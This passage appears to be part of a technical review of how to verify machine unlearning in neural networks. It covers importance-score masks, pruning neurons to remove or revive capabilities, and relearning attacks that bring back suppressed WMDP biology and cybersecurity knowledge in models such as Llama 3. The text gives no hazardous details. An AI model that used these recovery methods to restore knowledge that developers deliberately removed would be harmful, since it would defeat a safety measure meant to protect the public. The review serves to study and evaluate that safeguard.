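If high scores mark the weights that hold a class, masks for different classes should differ. Habbati and colleagues measured the overlap between two masks as the number of weights in both divided by the number in either. Two random halves of a network overlap by 0.333 on this measure. On CIFAR-10, the mask for the forgotten class overlapped with other classes' masks by 0.397 and with a mask computed on the retain set by 0.395. On CIFAR-100, the overlaps were 0.405 and 0.400.

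The paper concludes that the masks would be much the same for any class. I don't think the numbers support this. An overlap of 0.397 means that two masks share about 57% of their weights, when chance alone would give 50%. The overlap would be close to 1 if the scores picked the same weights for every class, but masks for different classes are mostly different.

Different masks could still be uninformative, because the differences might be noise from the particular images used. Computing the mask for one class twice, from separate sets of its images, would test this. High overlap between the two would show that the score reflects something stable about the class. Habbati and colleagues don't report this comparison. Their nearest one uses the same images with scrambled labels and gives an overlap of 0.674, so the mask depends a good deal on the images even when the labels are wrong. They also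 report that the saliency mask overlaps with random masks exactly as chance predicts, but any fixed list of weights would do the same.

The Fisher mask overlapped with the saliency mask by 0.83 on CIFAR-10 and 0.94 on CIFAR-100, so the two shared 91% and 97% of their weights. Its results are therefore closer to a repeat of the saliency condition than to an independent test of another score.

### What a check on the top weights would report

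Suppose a verifier lists the top-scoring half of the weights before unlearning, then measures how many of them changed. The table shows the share of those weights that each condition allowed to change on CIFAR-10. The figures for early layers follow from how much of the saliency mask falls in each layer.

| | Top-scoring half free to change | Other half free to change | Prototype recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
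| Saliency mask | 100% | 0% | 93.2% |
| Random mask | about 50% | about 50% | 93.9% |
| No mask | 100% | 100% | 93.6% |
| Early layers only | 28% | 21% | 92.1% |

The saliency mask passes this check perfectly and the random mask fails it, but the forgotten class is equally easy to recover from both networks. The check's result depends on which weights the developer allowed to change.

Counting the unchanged top-scoring weights would not have helped a verifier predict recovery, even though those weights should still hold whatever they stored. In the early-layer condition, 72% of the top-scoring weights kept their exact values and the class survived, but it survived just as well when all of them were free to change. A real check would probably use a list shorter than half the network's weights. The 10% masks are the closest test of that, and they covered only three classes.

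These results come from unlearning whole classes with one relabelling loss in one small image architecture, ResNet-18, which has about 11 million weights. Language models differ from it in size and in how they store information. The experiment also didn't test SNIP scores, which might select different weights because they take each weight's magnitude into account.

### Gains from choosing weights by score

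Other researchers report gains from choosing weights by score in language models. Jia and colleagues compared one such method, WAGLE, with random selection and with changing all the weights. Such gains are compatible with the image results, because a score might find weights that a developer can change with little damage elsewhere, whether or not those weights hold the capability. But *SoK* describes controlled experiments in which updating randomly chosen regions of a language model worked just as well for unlearning.

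In *Storage Is Not Strategy*, Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026) treat where a fact is stored and what to change as separate questions. They put 36 invented facts into a model through known sets of weights, then tested whether a score could identify the right set. It did so almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.981. (AUROC is the probability that a correct location scores higher than an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance.) But the set that stored a fact was the better one to change for only 17 of the 36 facts. For 35 of the 36, the better choice was LoRA, a small set of added weights, regardless of where the fact was stored.

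Qian and colleagues therefore score groups of weights by what the planned update would do. For each group, they multiply the update by the gradient of several losses to predict its effect on each. If F is the predicted forgetting, R and P the predicted damage to the retain set and to other protected behaviour, and N the predicted change on neutral material, the score is

(F − max(R, P, 0)) / (|N| + ε)

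where ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. They compared their method with ten other ways of choosing weights, under NPO and a simplified version of it called SimNPO. On facts derived from TOFU, its average result was better in 19 of 20 comparisons, though several margins were close to zero. The full method can also revise its choice of weights during unlearning, so the score may not deserve all the credit.

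The high-scoring weights for NPO and for SimNPO had an overlap of only about 0.143. Where a model stores a fact doesn't depend on which loss a developer plans to use, so at least one of these sets of weights, and probably both, reflects the update more than where the fact is stored. A verifier who used such a set would be checking whether the developer had chosen an effective update.

There is some evidence that location matters when it is actually known. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) trained language models with one and seven billion weights on personal details of invented people, letting the details of each group of people change only that group's own random 5% of the eligible weights. Three groups formed the forget set. They then ran existing unlearning methods and measured whether the weights that held the forget set changed more than the others. For email addresses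 in the smaller model, SimNPO scored 0.515, where 0.5 is chance, even though it suppressed the answers well. None of the existing methods did much better than chance.

Boglioni and colleagues also gave the true list of weights to a simple method that combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. This method suppressed the email addresses about as well as SimNPO. After further training on other people's details, it leaked fewer email addresses than any other method, but SimNPO resisted this attack equally well for phone numbers and driver's licences.

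This result is the best support here for the idea behind the check, since a verifier with the true list could have detected that SimNPO was changing weights almost indiscriminately. But importance scores don't supply that list. MemFlex, one of the methods that failed, uses gradients to choose which parts of the model to change. The comparison also can't separate the effect of choosing the right weights from the effect of the training method, because the three existing methods don't use the simple loss that was applied to the weights on the true list. Applying that loss to an equal number of random weights would separate the two effects. *Mechanistic Unlearning* (2024) includes a control of this kind for language models, with random selections containing as many weights as the targeted ones.

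## What happens when the highest-scoring parts are deleted

Deleting parts of a network tests an importance score more directly than using a mask, which only limits which weights an update may change. After a deletion, the experimenter can measure what the network still does without the deleted part. Researchers have deleted parts of language models both to remove a capability and to bring back one that seemed gone. Most of them deleted whole neurons, which are the individual units in a layer, by setting the weights into and out of each one to zero.

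### Deleting the neurons that respond to code

Pochinkov and Schoots (2024), in *Dissecting Language Models*, tried to make language models lose the ability to predict code. Their scores come from activations, not gradients. Most neurons have activations near zero on most inputs, so they reasoned that a neuron with large activations on some dataset probably matters there. Their usual score compares a neuron's activations on the forget set (code from GitHub) with those on the retain set (general text):

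score = average |activation| on forget set / (average |activation| on retain set + ε)

where ε again prevents division by zero. They deleted the top-scoring 2% of the feed-forward neurons, recomputed the scores, and repeated this 50 times. They recomputed because other parts of a network sometimes take over the work of a deleted part, and it gave slightly better results than choosing all the neurons in one step from the original model's activations.

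Deleting the highest-scoring parts reduced accuracy on code much more than on general text. In an OPT model with 6.7 billion weights, code accuracy had fallen by about 35% when general text accuracy was down 5%, and by about 80% when general text accuracy was down 20%. Python was harder to separate from other programming languages than code was from general text.

How well this worked also depended on the model and on which type of neuron they deleted. In an OPT model with 1.3 billion weights, the largest gap between the drop on code and the drop on general text was 59.6 points with feed-forward neurons and 28.4 with attention neurons. In a Pythia model of similar size, the gaps were 46.2 and 46.6. Pochinkov and Schoots think the difference may come from dropout, a technique that switches off random neurons at each training step and was used to train OPT but not Pythia.

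They also suspected that methods like theirs are more likely than other ways of controlling a model to remove a behaviour rather than hide it. They didn't test this by retraining the pruned models because of the cost. In an image classifier, their method cut accuracy on rockets from 93.9% to 0% and barely affected the other classes. But Habbati and colleagues later cut accuracy on a class to 0% while its images remained almost fully recoverable from the activations, so the rocket result is weak evidence of removal.

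As in the activation-based method, a verifier using gradient scores can divide each model part's importance on the forget set by its importance on the retain set, and can recompute the scores after each round of deletions. But gradient scores behave differently from activation scores because gradients contain the prediction error, which inflates them whenever a model does badly.

The four-fact network is equivalent to a network with one hidden neuron, whose activation on question i is aᵢ and whose outgoing weight is the gate. The neuron's average absolute activation is 4 after training, 4 with the gate closed and 0 with the facts erased. This score therefore distinguishes suppression from removal here, which SNIP could not do. This works only because the gate comes after the neuron. If unlearning changed an earlier layer so that the neuron no longer responded, its activation would be zero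 even though its outgoing weight was intact.

### Location names came back after retraining

In *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts*, Lo, Cohen and Barez (2024) fine-tuned three small language models to find names of people, places and organisations in news text, then tried to delete the concept of a location name. They scored each neuron by how much its average activation on location words differed from its average on other words. They then zeroed the top-scoring half of the neurons and retrained the models on the original task.

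The table shows the F1 score for all kinds of name, averaged over three runs. F1 combines the share of reported names that are correct with the share of real names that the model finds. A perfect score is 1.

| | DistilBERT, location neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, location neurons deleted | DistilGPT2, random neurons deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before deletion | 0.937 | 0.434 | 0.443 |
| After deletion | 0.034 | 0.385 | 0.219 |
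| After 2 epochs of retraining | 0.915 | 0.454 | 0.330 |
| After 8 epochs of retraining | 0.928 | 0.507 | 0.453 |

DistilBERT recovered nearly all its performance in two epochs (passes through the training data), and Lo and colleagues conclude that models quickly relearn deleted concepts. But the retraining data included labelled locations, and the original fine-tuning had taken only three epochs, so the surviving half of the network may have learned the task again from the data. Without a comparison model that had never learned the task, the speed of recovery doesn't show that any knowledge survived the deletion.

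The DistilGPT2 results are a bigger problem for the score. Deleting the neurons with the highest location scores lowered F1 by 0.049, while deleting random neurons lowered it by 0.224. This suggests that in this model a high score was a poor indicator of a neuron's importance to the task, although Lo and colleagues take the smaller drop as confirmation that they had removed important features.

They didn't run the random comparison on DistilBERT, so it's possible that deleting any half of its neurons would have done severe damage. The damage also wasn't specific to locations, since F1 fell by 95% on location names and by 96% on all names.

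After retraining, Lo and colleagues scored the neurons again to find where the concept had reappeared. In DistilBERT, the last layer's share of the high-scoring neurons fell from 22% to 9%, and the share in layer 4, two layers earlier, rose from 14% to 20%. In GPT-2, a larger model, the high-scoring neurons ended up spread more evenly across the layers. Some neurons acquired the concept while keeping part of an old one. One neuron in DistilBERT's layer 5 had responded most strongly to words such as "Bronze" and "Egyptian". After two epochs, the words it responded to most strongly included "Damascus" and "Venezuelan", and after eight epochs they included "Bronze" again.

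These scores are based on rank, so they can show where the response to locations is strongest but not how much the network has learned about them. Some neurons will rank highest even in a network that has never learned to label locations. The shift still matters for a verifier who tracks a list of neurons made before unlearning, because a capability can return in neurons that weren't on the list.

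### Deleting neurons to bring a capability back

Deletion can also uncover a capability that another part of the network is suppressing. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) trained a small Transformer on several tasks, including counting how often a given letter, almost always *a*, occurs in a string. They then fine-tuned the model to count *b*. In some versions of the fine-tuning data, every string had one more *b* than *a*, so the model could get the right answer by counting *a* and adding one.

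Fine-tuning made the model much worse at counting occurrences of a. To test whether the ability had survived, Jain and colleagues looked for the neurons whose deletion would most reduce the loss on counting a. If fine-tuning had only added a small modification, which they call a wrapper, on top of the old ability, deleting the wrapper should restore the ability. When they had fine-tuned with a learning rate one hundredth of the average pretraining rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons did restore it and made the model worse at counting b. Linear classifiers could also still recover the count of a from the fine-tuned model's activations.

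This kind of search needs the sign of the score. The pruning estimate −w·gradient is positive for a weight that supports the capability and negative for one that suppresses it, but SNIP discards the sign. In the version of the four-fact network where unlearning adds a weight bᵢ = −aᵢ to cancel each fact, every aᵢ and every bᵢ has a SNIP score of 0.5. The signed estimate predicts that deleting one aᵢ would raise the average loss by 0.5 and that deleting one bᵢ would lower it by 0.5. The true changes are a rise of 0.83 and a fall of 0.17. Deleting all the weights with the top SNIP scores removes both the facts and the weights that cancel them, so the output stays at zero. Deleting only the weights with negative estimates restores all four facts to 98.2%.

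The conditions in Jain and colleagues' experiment favoured this kind of revival. Reusing the old ability helped the model fit the fine-tuning data, and the small learning rate limited how far the weights could move. When the rate was ten times higher, linear classifiers recovered the count of "a" less accurately. Jain and colleagues also studied ordinary fine-tuning, whereas an unlearning method is designed to remove the capability.

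Later work by Yang and colleagues suggests that the neurons that lower the probability of the forgotten answer are similar targets in unlearned language models. Deleting those neurons would be the obvious next test.

### A failed revival proves little

If deleting a few neurons brings a capability back, unlearning had not removed it. The remaining weights are unchanged, so they must already have contained whatever the capability needs.

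However, the choice of which neurons to delete can itself carry information, because the tester uses correct answers to make it. Choosing 15 neurons out of 1,000 can encode about 109 bits, in principle enough for the answers to 109 yes-or-no questions. This could account for the recovery of a short list of facts, so the tester should choose the neurons using some questions and measure recovery on others. Running the same search on a model that never had the capability could also help. Information carried by the choice is a much less plausible explanation for Jain and colleagues' result, because 15 deletions could hardly encode a procedure for counting letters in arbitrary strings.

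A failed revival is much weaker evidence of removal, because deletion can undo only some kinds of suppression. Deleting the cancelling weights bᵢ works because setting them to zero stops the cancellation. Reopening a closed gate requires raising a weight from zero, which no combination of deletions can do, so every attempt at revival fails even though all four facts are still in the weights.

The search could also miss a set of deletions that would have worked. There are more than 10³² ways to choose 15 neurons out of 1,000, so the tester has to rely on a score to decide which to try. *Robust LLM Unlearning with MUDMAN* (Sondej, Yang et al., 2025) explains that if unlearning changes the weights into a neuron so that it stays inactive, backpropagation (the procedure that computes gradients) can't update the weights on either side of it. SNIP and Fisher scores for those weights are then zero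 on the forget set, as is the neuron's activation score, so a tester guided by any of these scores has no reason to examine that neuron.

The same difficulty arises when deletion is used to remove a capability. If the model can still perform the task afterward, the capability has survived. If the model fails, the deletion may have removed what the capability needs, or only blocked one way of producing the output. A network can also fail a test of one capability because of general damage, as DistilBERT's poor performance on every kind of name suggests.

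### When capabilities share neurons

Both uses of deletion are easiest when a capability has its own neurons. Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025), in *On the creation of narrow AI*, tested whether capabilities are separated this way in small networks trained on artificial tasks. Each basic task was to tell whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. Each composite task was to do the same for all nine bits of three basic tasks. The networks learned six basic tasks and two composite tasks that had no bits in common, and the researchers tried to remove one composite task while keeping the other.

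The researchers measured each neuron's importance by how much deleting it changed the loss on the task they wanted to keep. They then deleted neurons, starting with the least important, and retrained the network for 1,000 steps. A network can't learn a composite task from scratch in that time, so any recovery depended on something that had survived the deletion. In many networks, this brief retraining could still recover part of the task they were trying to remove, even after they had deleted as many neurons as they could without doing too much damage to the task they were keeping. Some neurons were important both to tasks they wanted to keep and to tasks they wanted to remove.

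The overlap between tasks varied a lot across networks that differed only in their random starting point. In some networks, the same procedure did remove the unwanted task. A verifier therefore can't assume that a deletion that worked in one network will work in another with the same architecture and training data.

Michaud and colleagues removed the unwanted task more reliably by continuing to train the networks on the composite task they wanted to keep, with a penalty called group lasso. The penalty is the square root of the sum of each neuron's squared weights, added up over all neurons. It pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero unless the task needs that neuron. Afterwards, the researchers couldn't recover the unwanted task at any level of pruning. But the training kept only one composite task, whereas a developer who removes dangerous knowledge from a general model wants to keep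 nearly everything else.

They also tested a gradient score on Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with about a billion weights. For each group of weights, they estimated the effect of deletion on the loss as

|Σ w·gradient|

summed over the weights in the group. This is SNIP applied to a group, with each weight's sign kept until after the addition. They compared the estimates with the changes they measured by actually deleting each group, using a batch of Python code.

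For neurons, the correlation between the logarithms of the estimated and measured effects was 0.80, so the score ranked them fairly well. For dimensions of the residual stream, it was 0.05, so the score was almost useless for ranking them. The residual stream is the list of numbers that each layer of a Transformer reads from and adds to, so deleting one dimension means deleting weights in every layer. A linear estimate is less likely to be accurate for such a large change.

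Even for neurons, a good estimate of immediate damage didn't predict the outcome after retraining. Michaud and colleagues pruned the model to specialise it in Python, deleting either the lowest-scoring parts or random ones. The model pruned by score did better at first, but more training on Python closed the gap. In one comparison, with half the neurons and a fifth of the residual dimensions deleted, the randomly pruned model was at a loss of 1.301 when the model pruned by score got back to the original loss of about 1.3. Python apparently didn't depend on a separate set of high-scoring parts, though thousands of steps of retraining could also have hidden a real difference. Michaud and colleagues measured these models only on Python, so the experiment doesn't show what else pruning removed.

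### Deleting weights instead of neurons

If neurons serve several capabilities, deleting individual weights should damage other capabilities less than deleting whole neurons. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]*, a forum post about the project that produced MUDMAN, gives some support for this. It says that deleting weights by importance works "much better than ablating neurons, because it's more granular". But the post gives no figures for this comparison and lists the method among those that failed.

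Sondej and colleagues ran hundreds of small experiments, including some that edited weights directly. Almost all the methods raised the loss on the forget set, but retraining usually restored the capability immediately. The quick recovery that Lo and colleagues reported therefore seems less likely to be peculiar to their three models, although this doesn't settle whether the knowledge survived in either case. Choosing finer parts to delete was evidently not enough to make the removal last in Sondej and colleagues' experiments.

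In the post, unlearning "The capital of France is Paris" also weakened "The capital of Italy is Rome" about 75% as strongly. The effect barely carried over to languages with other alphabets, which suggests that unlearning mostly damaged the model's handling of the English word "capital" in that context. An importance score computed on the Paris sentence could likewise be high for weights that process the word but store nothing specific to France.

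The project's later method, disruption masking, updates weights rather than deleting parts of the model. It applies an unlearning update to a weight only if the update has the same sign as an update that would improve performance on the retain set. This protects shared weights from changes that would damage what the model should keep. Sondej and colleagues found that the masking accounted for most of their improvement over an earlier method.

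They also tried locating the weights behind a capability only once, before unlearning, and targeting those same weights throughout. At first this worked about as well as a more compute-intensive method that repeatedly retrained a copy of the model to bring the capability back. Later in unlearning it performed worse than that method, apparently because the original list of weights had become outdated. A verifier who records the original model's top-scoring weights and then examines only those weights in the unlearned model would also be relying on an outdated list.

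## What retraining recovers, and which measures of the weights predict it

Relearning tests can find kinds of suppression that deletion misses, such as a closed gate, because training can move weights in either direction. Researchers usually judge checks that need less compute by how well they agree with a relearning test. But training can also teach a model a capability it no longer has, as it may have done in Lo and colleagues' experiment.

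### Training on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that separates recovery from fresh teaching. They start from a strict definition of removal. Suppose a model has learned that the World Health Organization dates from 1948, and imagine a second model whose training data gave the year as 1949. If unlearning removes the fact, the two sets of unlearned weights should differ only through the randomness of training. In symbols,

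I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where Y is the right answer, θ is the trained weights, U is the unlearning procedure and I is mutual information, which measures how much one quantity reveals about another. The definition applies only to facts that nobody could work out from general knowledge.

Nobody can compute this quantity for a real language model, so Deeb and Roger estimate it with an attack. They choose facts that can't be inferred from one another, unlearn all of them, and randomly split them into a training set T and a test set V. They then train the unlearned model on T and test it on V. Training on T doesn't teach the model the facts in V, so any answers about V that it recovers must come from information still in the weights. This recovery can happen if unlearning suppressed both sets in the same way, just as training on one fact in the four-fact network reopened the gate for the other three.

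They ran the test on four datasets, using parts of 157 questions, four for training and one for testing:

- Years asks when major events of the 20th century happened.
- MMLU supplies ten groups of subjects with little in common. Five of these serve as the forget set and five as the retain set.
- WMDP-Deduped keeps 785 of the WMDP questions on biology and cybersecurity, after aggressive filtering for questions that overlap or test a skill.
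- Random Birthdays pairs invented names with random birth years, which the model first has to learn by fine-tuning.

Only the birthdays are certain to be independent. Deeb and Roger confirmed their independence by training a model that had never seen the dataset on four of its five parts. The model's best accuracy on the fifth was 31.2%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing. The other datasets have no such control, because no copy of the model lacks those facts.

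They also checked that the test detects knowledge known to be present. They taught a model the birthdays while freezing the second half of its layers, so the facts had to go into the first half. Then they froze the first half and trained the second half to forget some birthdays and keep others. Accuracy fell to 35% on the birthdays to forget and stayed at 82% on the ones to keep. Training on T quickly brought accuracy on the forgotten birthdays back to 83%.

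### How much came back

Deeb and Roger mainly tested Llama 3 8B with three unlearning methods: RMU, training on wrong answers, and gradient difference, which combines gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set. They chose settings that cost the model at most 5% of its accuracy on the retain set. Their measure of success for the attack was

recovery rate = accuracy on V of the unlearned model after training on T / accuracy on V of the original model after the same training

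For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. This rate slightly overstates how much retraining recovered, because it includes correct guesses. If the original model scored 60%, a model that had lost everything would still score about 25% by guessing, a recovery rate of 42%. A recovery rate of 88% would mean an accuracy of 53%, or about 79% of the original's margin over guessing. Even after accounting for guessing, the methods mostly suppressed the facts rather than removing them.

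With RMU on Years, accuracy after retraining remained high even when unlearning was strong enough to reduce retain accuracy to 25%. The need to preserve other abilities therefore doesn't explain why unlearning failed to remove the capability.

Deeb and Roger also tested the Zephyr-7B model that Li and colleagues had released after applying RMU, and recovered most of the accuracy it had lost on WMDP-Deduped. This suggests that RMU suppressed the knowledge rather than removing it, and is better evidence than Li and colleagues' failure to recover the knowledge with linear probes.

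On the birthdays, RMU still had a high recovery rate, but the other two methods had rates below 35%. If the original model answered nearly every birthday question correctly, that is about the accuracy of the model that had never seen the birthdays. These two methods therefore appeared to remove facts learned in fine-tuning but only suppress facts learned in pretraining. Deeb and Roger suspect that fine-tuning makes shallow changes that are easy to reverse. They tried only one dataset of this kind. But TOFU also teaches its facts by fine-tuning, so success on it may be weak evidence that a method can remove dangerous knowledge learned in pretraining.

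Even this result depended on the data. An early version of Random Birthdays accidentally listed a few names twice with different birth years, and retraining recovered the information on that version. Deeb and Roger replaced the duplicates after a reviewer's question. Retraining then failed to recover most of the information when the unlearning method was gradient difference or training on wrong answers.

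Some newer methods resist retraining much better. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on Llama-3.1-8B, but with 100 passes through T instead of Deeb and Roger's six. The table gives the average probability of the right answer as a percentage.

| | Cybersecurity, unlearned | Cybersecurity, retrained on T | Biology, unlearned | Biology, retrained on T |
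|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 25.1 | 57.0 | 29.0 | 69.0 |
| NPO | 23.9 | 57.1 | 25.9 | 66.7 |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
| MLP Breaking + CIR + MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The original model scored 57.6 on cybersecurity and 64.0 on biology. MLP Breaking trains the feed-forward layers so that their outputs on the forget set no longer point in the original direction. CIR removes patterns that many inputs share from each weight update. Xiao and colleagues propose the MCU method.

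The test sets were small: a fifth of the questions, or about 41 on cybersecurity and 29 on biology. The 3.3-point difference between the last two rows on biology is therefore about one question. The fall from 58.8 to 29.7 when CIR is added is far too large to dismiss because of the small test sets.

After gradient ascent, retraining raised the biology score to 69.0, five points above the original model's. If the facts in T and V are independent, the model can't have learned anything new about V from T. Retraining may instead have made the model more confident in answering multiple-choice questions. Deeb and Roger allow for this by giving the original model the same training, but the table has no such baseline.

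### When accuracy returns for another reason

Training on unrelated data is one way to avoid teaching the model the forgotten material. In 2026, a researcher trained six unlearned versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems. Before unlearning, the model had answered 73.2% of the WMDP biology questions correctly.

| | WMDP biology, before training | WMDP biology, after | MMLU, before training | MMLU, after |
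|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 62.5% | 59.2% |
| ILU-RMU | 34.0% | 57.8% | 65.3% | 59.4% |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| NPO-ILU | 27.2% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 57.1% |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 47.3% | 41.1% |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 24.9% | 54.7% |

(ILU marks variants of RMU and NPO, and IDK-AP trains a model to say that it doesn't know.)

After retraining on arithmetic problems, which contain no virology, the RMU model regained about 92% of what it had lost, while its general accuracy fell slightly. This is hard to explain unless RMU had suppressed the virology knowledge rather than removed it.

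Gradient difference had damaged its model so badly that it scored at chance on MMLU too. Training on arithmetic raised its MMLU and biology scores by nearly 30 points each, so much of the rise on biology probably came from repairing the model in general. Some knowledge of biology must have survived, since arithmetic couldn't supply it. But a model that can reason again can also rule out implausible options without knowing the hazardous details. Measuring that effect would require a comparison with a model of similar general ability that had never learned those details.

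The choice of training also makes the small rise for IDK-AP hard to interpret. The 5.2-point increase could mean that little knowledge remained, that arithmetic was the wrong material to train on, or that the training was too short.

Multiple-choice accuracy can also return without much understanding, because the model only has to rank one option above the other three. The NPO model gained 22.5 points even though it wrote incoherent text in response to every prompt.

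The researcher also tested an intervention that involved no training, which removed a direction from the unlearned model's activations. This direction was the average difference between the original and unlearned models' activations on the forget set. Biology accuracy rose from 28.0% to 53.9% for RMU and from 34.3% to 57.9% for ILU-RMU. In a sample of the answers that changed from wrong to right, the written reasoning supported only 40% for RMU and 47% for ILU-RMU. A smaller check after the arithmetic training found a similar pattern.

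Those percentages overstate the problem, because even on questions the unlearned models answered correctly both before and after the intervention, their reasoning was sound only 63% and 60% of the time. Unlearning had therefore damaged their explanations in general. Lucky guesses also account for about 29% of a model's right answers if it scores 53.9% by knowing some answers and guessing the rest. The intervention recovered knowledge, but less than the rise in accuracy suggests.

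### Drift in the activations

A relearning test requires a training run for every combination of data and settings. If the knowledge is dangerous, testers may also have to handle the dangerous material. A measure that predicted the outcome without training would avoid much of this.

Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, looked for a measure that predicts recovery by comparing models before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning. They mainly trained Yi-6B to unlearn scientific abstracts and code, and Qwen-2.5-7B to unlearn mathematics problems, using gradient ascent, NPO, random labels and several variants. At each stage they computed the diagonal empirical Fisher and several measures of the activations.

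Xu and colleagues' summary measure uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions along which activations vary most. For each layer, they take the top two directions in the original model and measure how far the activations have moved in the plane those directions define. They average this distance over layers to get the mean PCA distance.

After a single unlearning request, the activations and Fisher values barely changed, and brief training on the forget set restored most of the lost accuracy. A verifier using the Fisher values would have correctly suspected that the capability remained. The harder cases involved 100 consecutive requests. The table shows results for gradient ascent on Yi-6B at three learning rates, averaged over four runs. The original model's accuracy on the forget set was 78.9%.

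| Learning rate | Accuracy after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning | PCA distance after unlearning | PCA distance after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 9.6 | 2.1 |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 11.5 | 1.4 |
| 0.00003 | about 0% | 2.1% | 133.2 | 104.6 |

Accuracy had collapsed in all three models, but the PCA distance was more than ten times as large in the one that didn't recover. The distance therefore predicted which model wouldn't recover, and accuracy did not. But that model, trained at the highest learning rate, was damaged well beyond the forget set. Its accuracy on the retain set also fell to zero and reached only 1.8% after relearning, and its activations had drifted almost as far on retain-set text (121.5) as on the forget set. No developer would release such a model, so this comparison doesn't show whether the distance can identify targeted removal.

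The Fisher values followed a similar pattern. At the highest learning rate, their distribution shifted towards lower values and stayed there after relearning, while at moderate rates it recovered. The model was making more errors, which alone should raise the values, so its weights had most likely lost much of their influence on the output. Xu and colleagues report these changes as shifts in a distribution, not as a Fisher score that a verifier could use to forecast recovery.

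They say the same signs appear across their models, datasets and methods, but they claim to predict recovery only for a fixed amount and source of relearning data. They set no thresholds and didn't test whether a rule fitted on some unlearning methods works on others.

A threshold on PCA distance would be difficult to set, because models with similar distances can recover to very different degrees. When Xu and colleagues combined gradient difference with the WAGLE mask, accuracy on the forget set fell to 37.8%, with a PCA distance of 11.8. Relearning raised forget-set accuracy only to 46.9%, while retain-set accuracy was 58.3%, down from 65.5% originally. The gradient-ascent model in the middle row of the table had almost the same distance, 11.5, but recovered completely.

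The relearning data probably explain much of the difference. The gradient-ascent model was retrained on the forget set, which could also have taught it the material again, while the WAGLE model was retrained only on part of the retain set. Some models ended up well above their original accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had improved the models' representations, but training on the test texts is a simpler explanation. In Xu and colleagues' main experiments, as little as 10% of the forget set was enough to restore performance, so they are right to call the WAGLE result only "seemingly irreversible".

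### Distance between the weights

Siddiqui, Weller and colleagues (2025), in *From Dormant to Deleted*, studied image classifiers that had to forget particular training examples. Unlearning reduced accuracy on those examples to around 50%. Training on the retain set alone then raised it to nearly 100%, although the retain set contained none of them. Accuracy stayed at 50% for a classifier retrained from scratch without the forgotten examples, which rules out the retain set as the source of the answers.

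Siddiqui and colleagues found that two properties of the weights predicted how well a model resisted relearning. One is the L2 distance between the original and the unlearned model, the square root of the sum of the squared changes in all the weights. The other is linear mode connectivity. To measure it, a tester blends the two models,

weights = (1 − t)·original + t·unlearned

and follows the loss as t goes from 0 to 1. If the loss stays low throughout, training can move between the two models without crossing a barrier. A model that is far from the original, or separated from it by high loss, should be harder to bring back.

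They used this finding to design new unlearning methods, which they report resist relearning better than earlier ones. This is stronger support than a correlation, because they changed the property deliberately and resistance improved. However, it does not test whether the distance measured for an unfamiliar method can predict how much of the capability will return.

L2 distance is easy to compute and needs neither gradients nor the forget set, but it depends on the scale of the weights. In the four-fact network, closing the gate moves the weights by 1 and erasing the facts moves them by 8. In the rescaled copy, the distances are 10 and 0.8, which reverses the order. Balancing the weights before measuring would correct for the rescaling, but it wouldn't expose a supplier who added large changes that had little effect.

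### Changes that retraining reverses slowly

To find which part of an unlearning update is undone by retraining, Xiao and colleagues applied PCA to the feed-forward activations of Llama-3.1-8B on the forget set and tracked each direction through unlearning and retraining. The few directions with the most variation, which they call dominant components, accounted for most of the change during unlearning. Retraining often reversed more than 90% of that change. The many minor components changed less and recovered less.

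They explain this with a simplified model in which activations respond linearly to small changes in the weights. If σ² is the variance along a direction, T the number of relearning steps and c a constant, then

share of the change reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−c·σ²·T)

If relearning has reversed 90% of the change along one direction, it has reversed only 2.3% along a direction with a hundredth of the variance. Reversing 90% along the second direction would take 100 times as many steps.

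Minor component unlearning (MCU) applies this idea by subtracting the dominant components from the activations before computing the unlearning loss, which pushes the changes towards the minor ones. To check whether the choice of components mattered, Xiao and colleagues also tried subtracting an equal number of middle or random directions. Retraining brought the cybersecurity score to 31.6 with the dominant components subtracted, 36.9 with the middle ones, 37.6 with random ones and 37.2 with nothing subtracted. Subtracting the dominant components therefore reduced how much retraining recovered, while subtracting random directions did not. The advantage remained when they compared models that had forgotten equally well before retraining (32.6 against 38.9).

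The distribution of change across components is a less convincing predictor of recovery. Xiao and colleagues report the same concentration in dominant components for NPO, RMU, MLP Breaking and the CIR versions of the last two, but these methods' cybersecurity scores after retraining range from 37.2 to 57.1. A verifier can't use a pattern common to all of them to identify which will resist retraining unless the pattern's strength correlates with recovery, and the paper reports no such correlation. MCU improved on the baseline in two other model families, Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B, but these were tests of MCU, not forecasts of how well unfamiliar methods would resist retraining.

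Unlearning can also last without selecting components. Using sharpness-aware minimisation instead of MCU, which means favouring weights around which the loss changes little, gave a lower cybersecurity score after retraining (28.5, compared with 31.6 for MCU). This result is only in the paper's appendix. Xiao and colleagues also chose how many components to subtract partly by how well the model resisted retraining, which gave MCU some advantage on the same test.

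The analysis of why CIR works approximates the curvature of the relearning loss with Fisher information. If a change in the weights lies along a direction with curvature λ, each relearning step with learning rate η multiplies the remaining change by 1 − ηλ. Changes along directions with high Fisher information therefore disappear fastest. If individual weights behave the same way, unlearning could pass a check for movement in the highest-scoring weights by making the changes that retraining would undo first.

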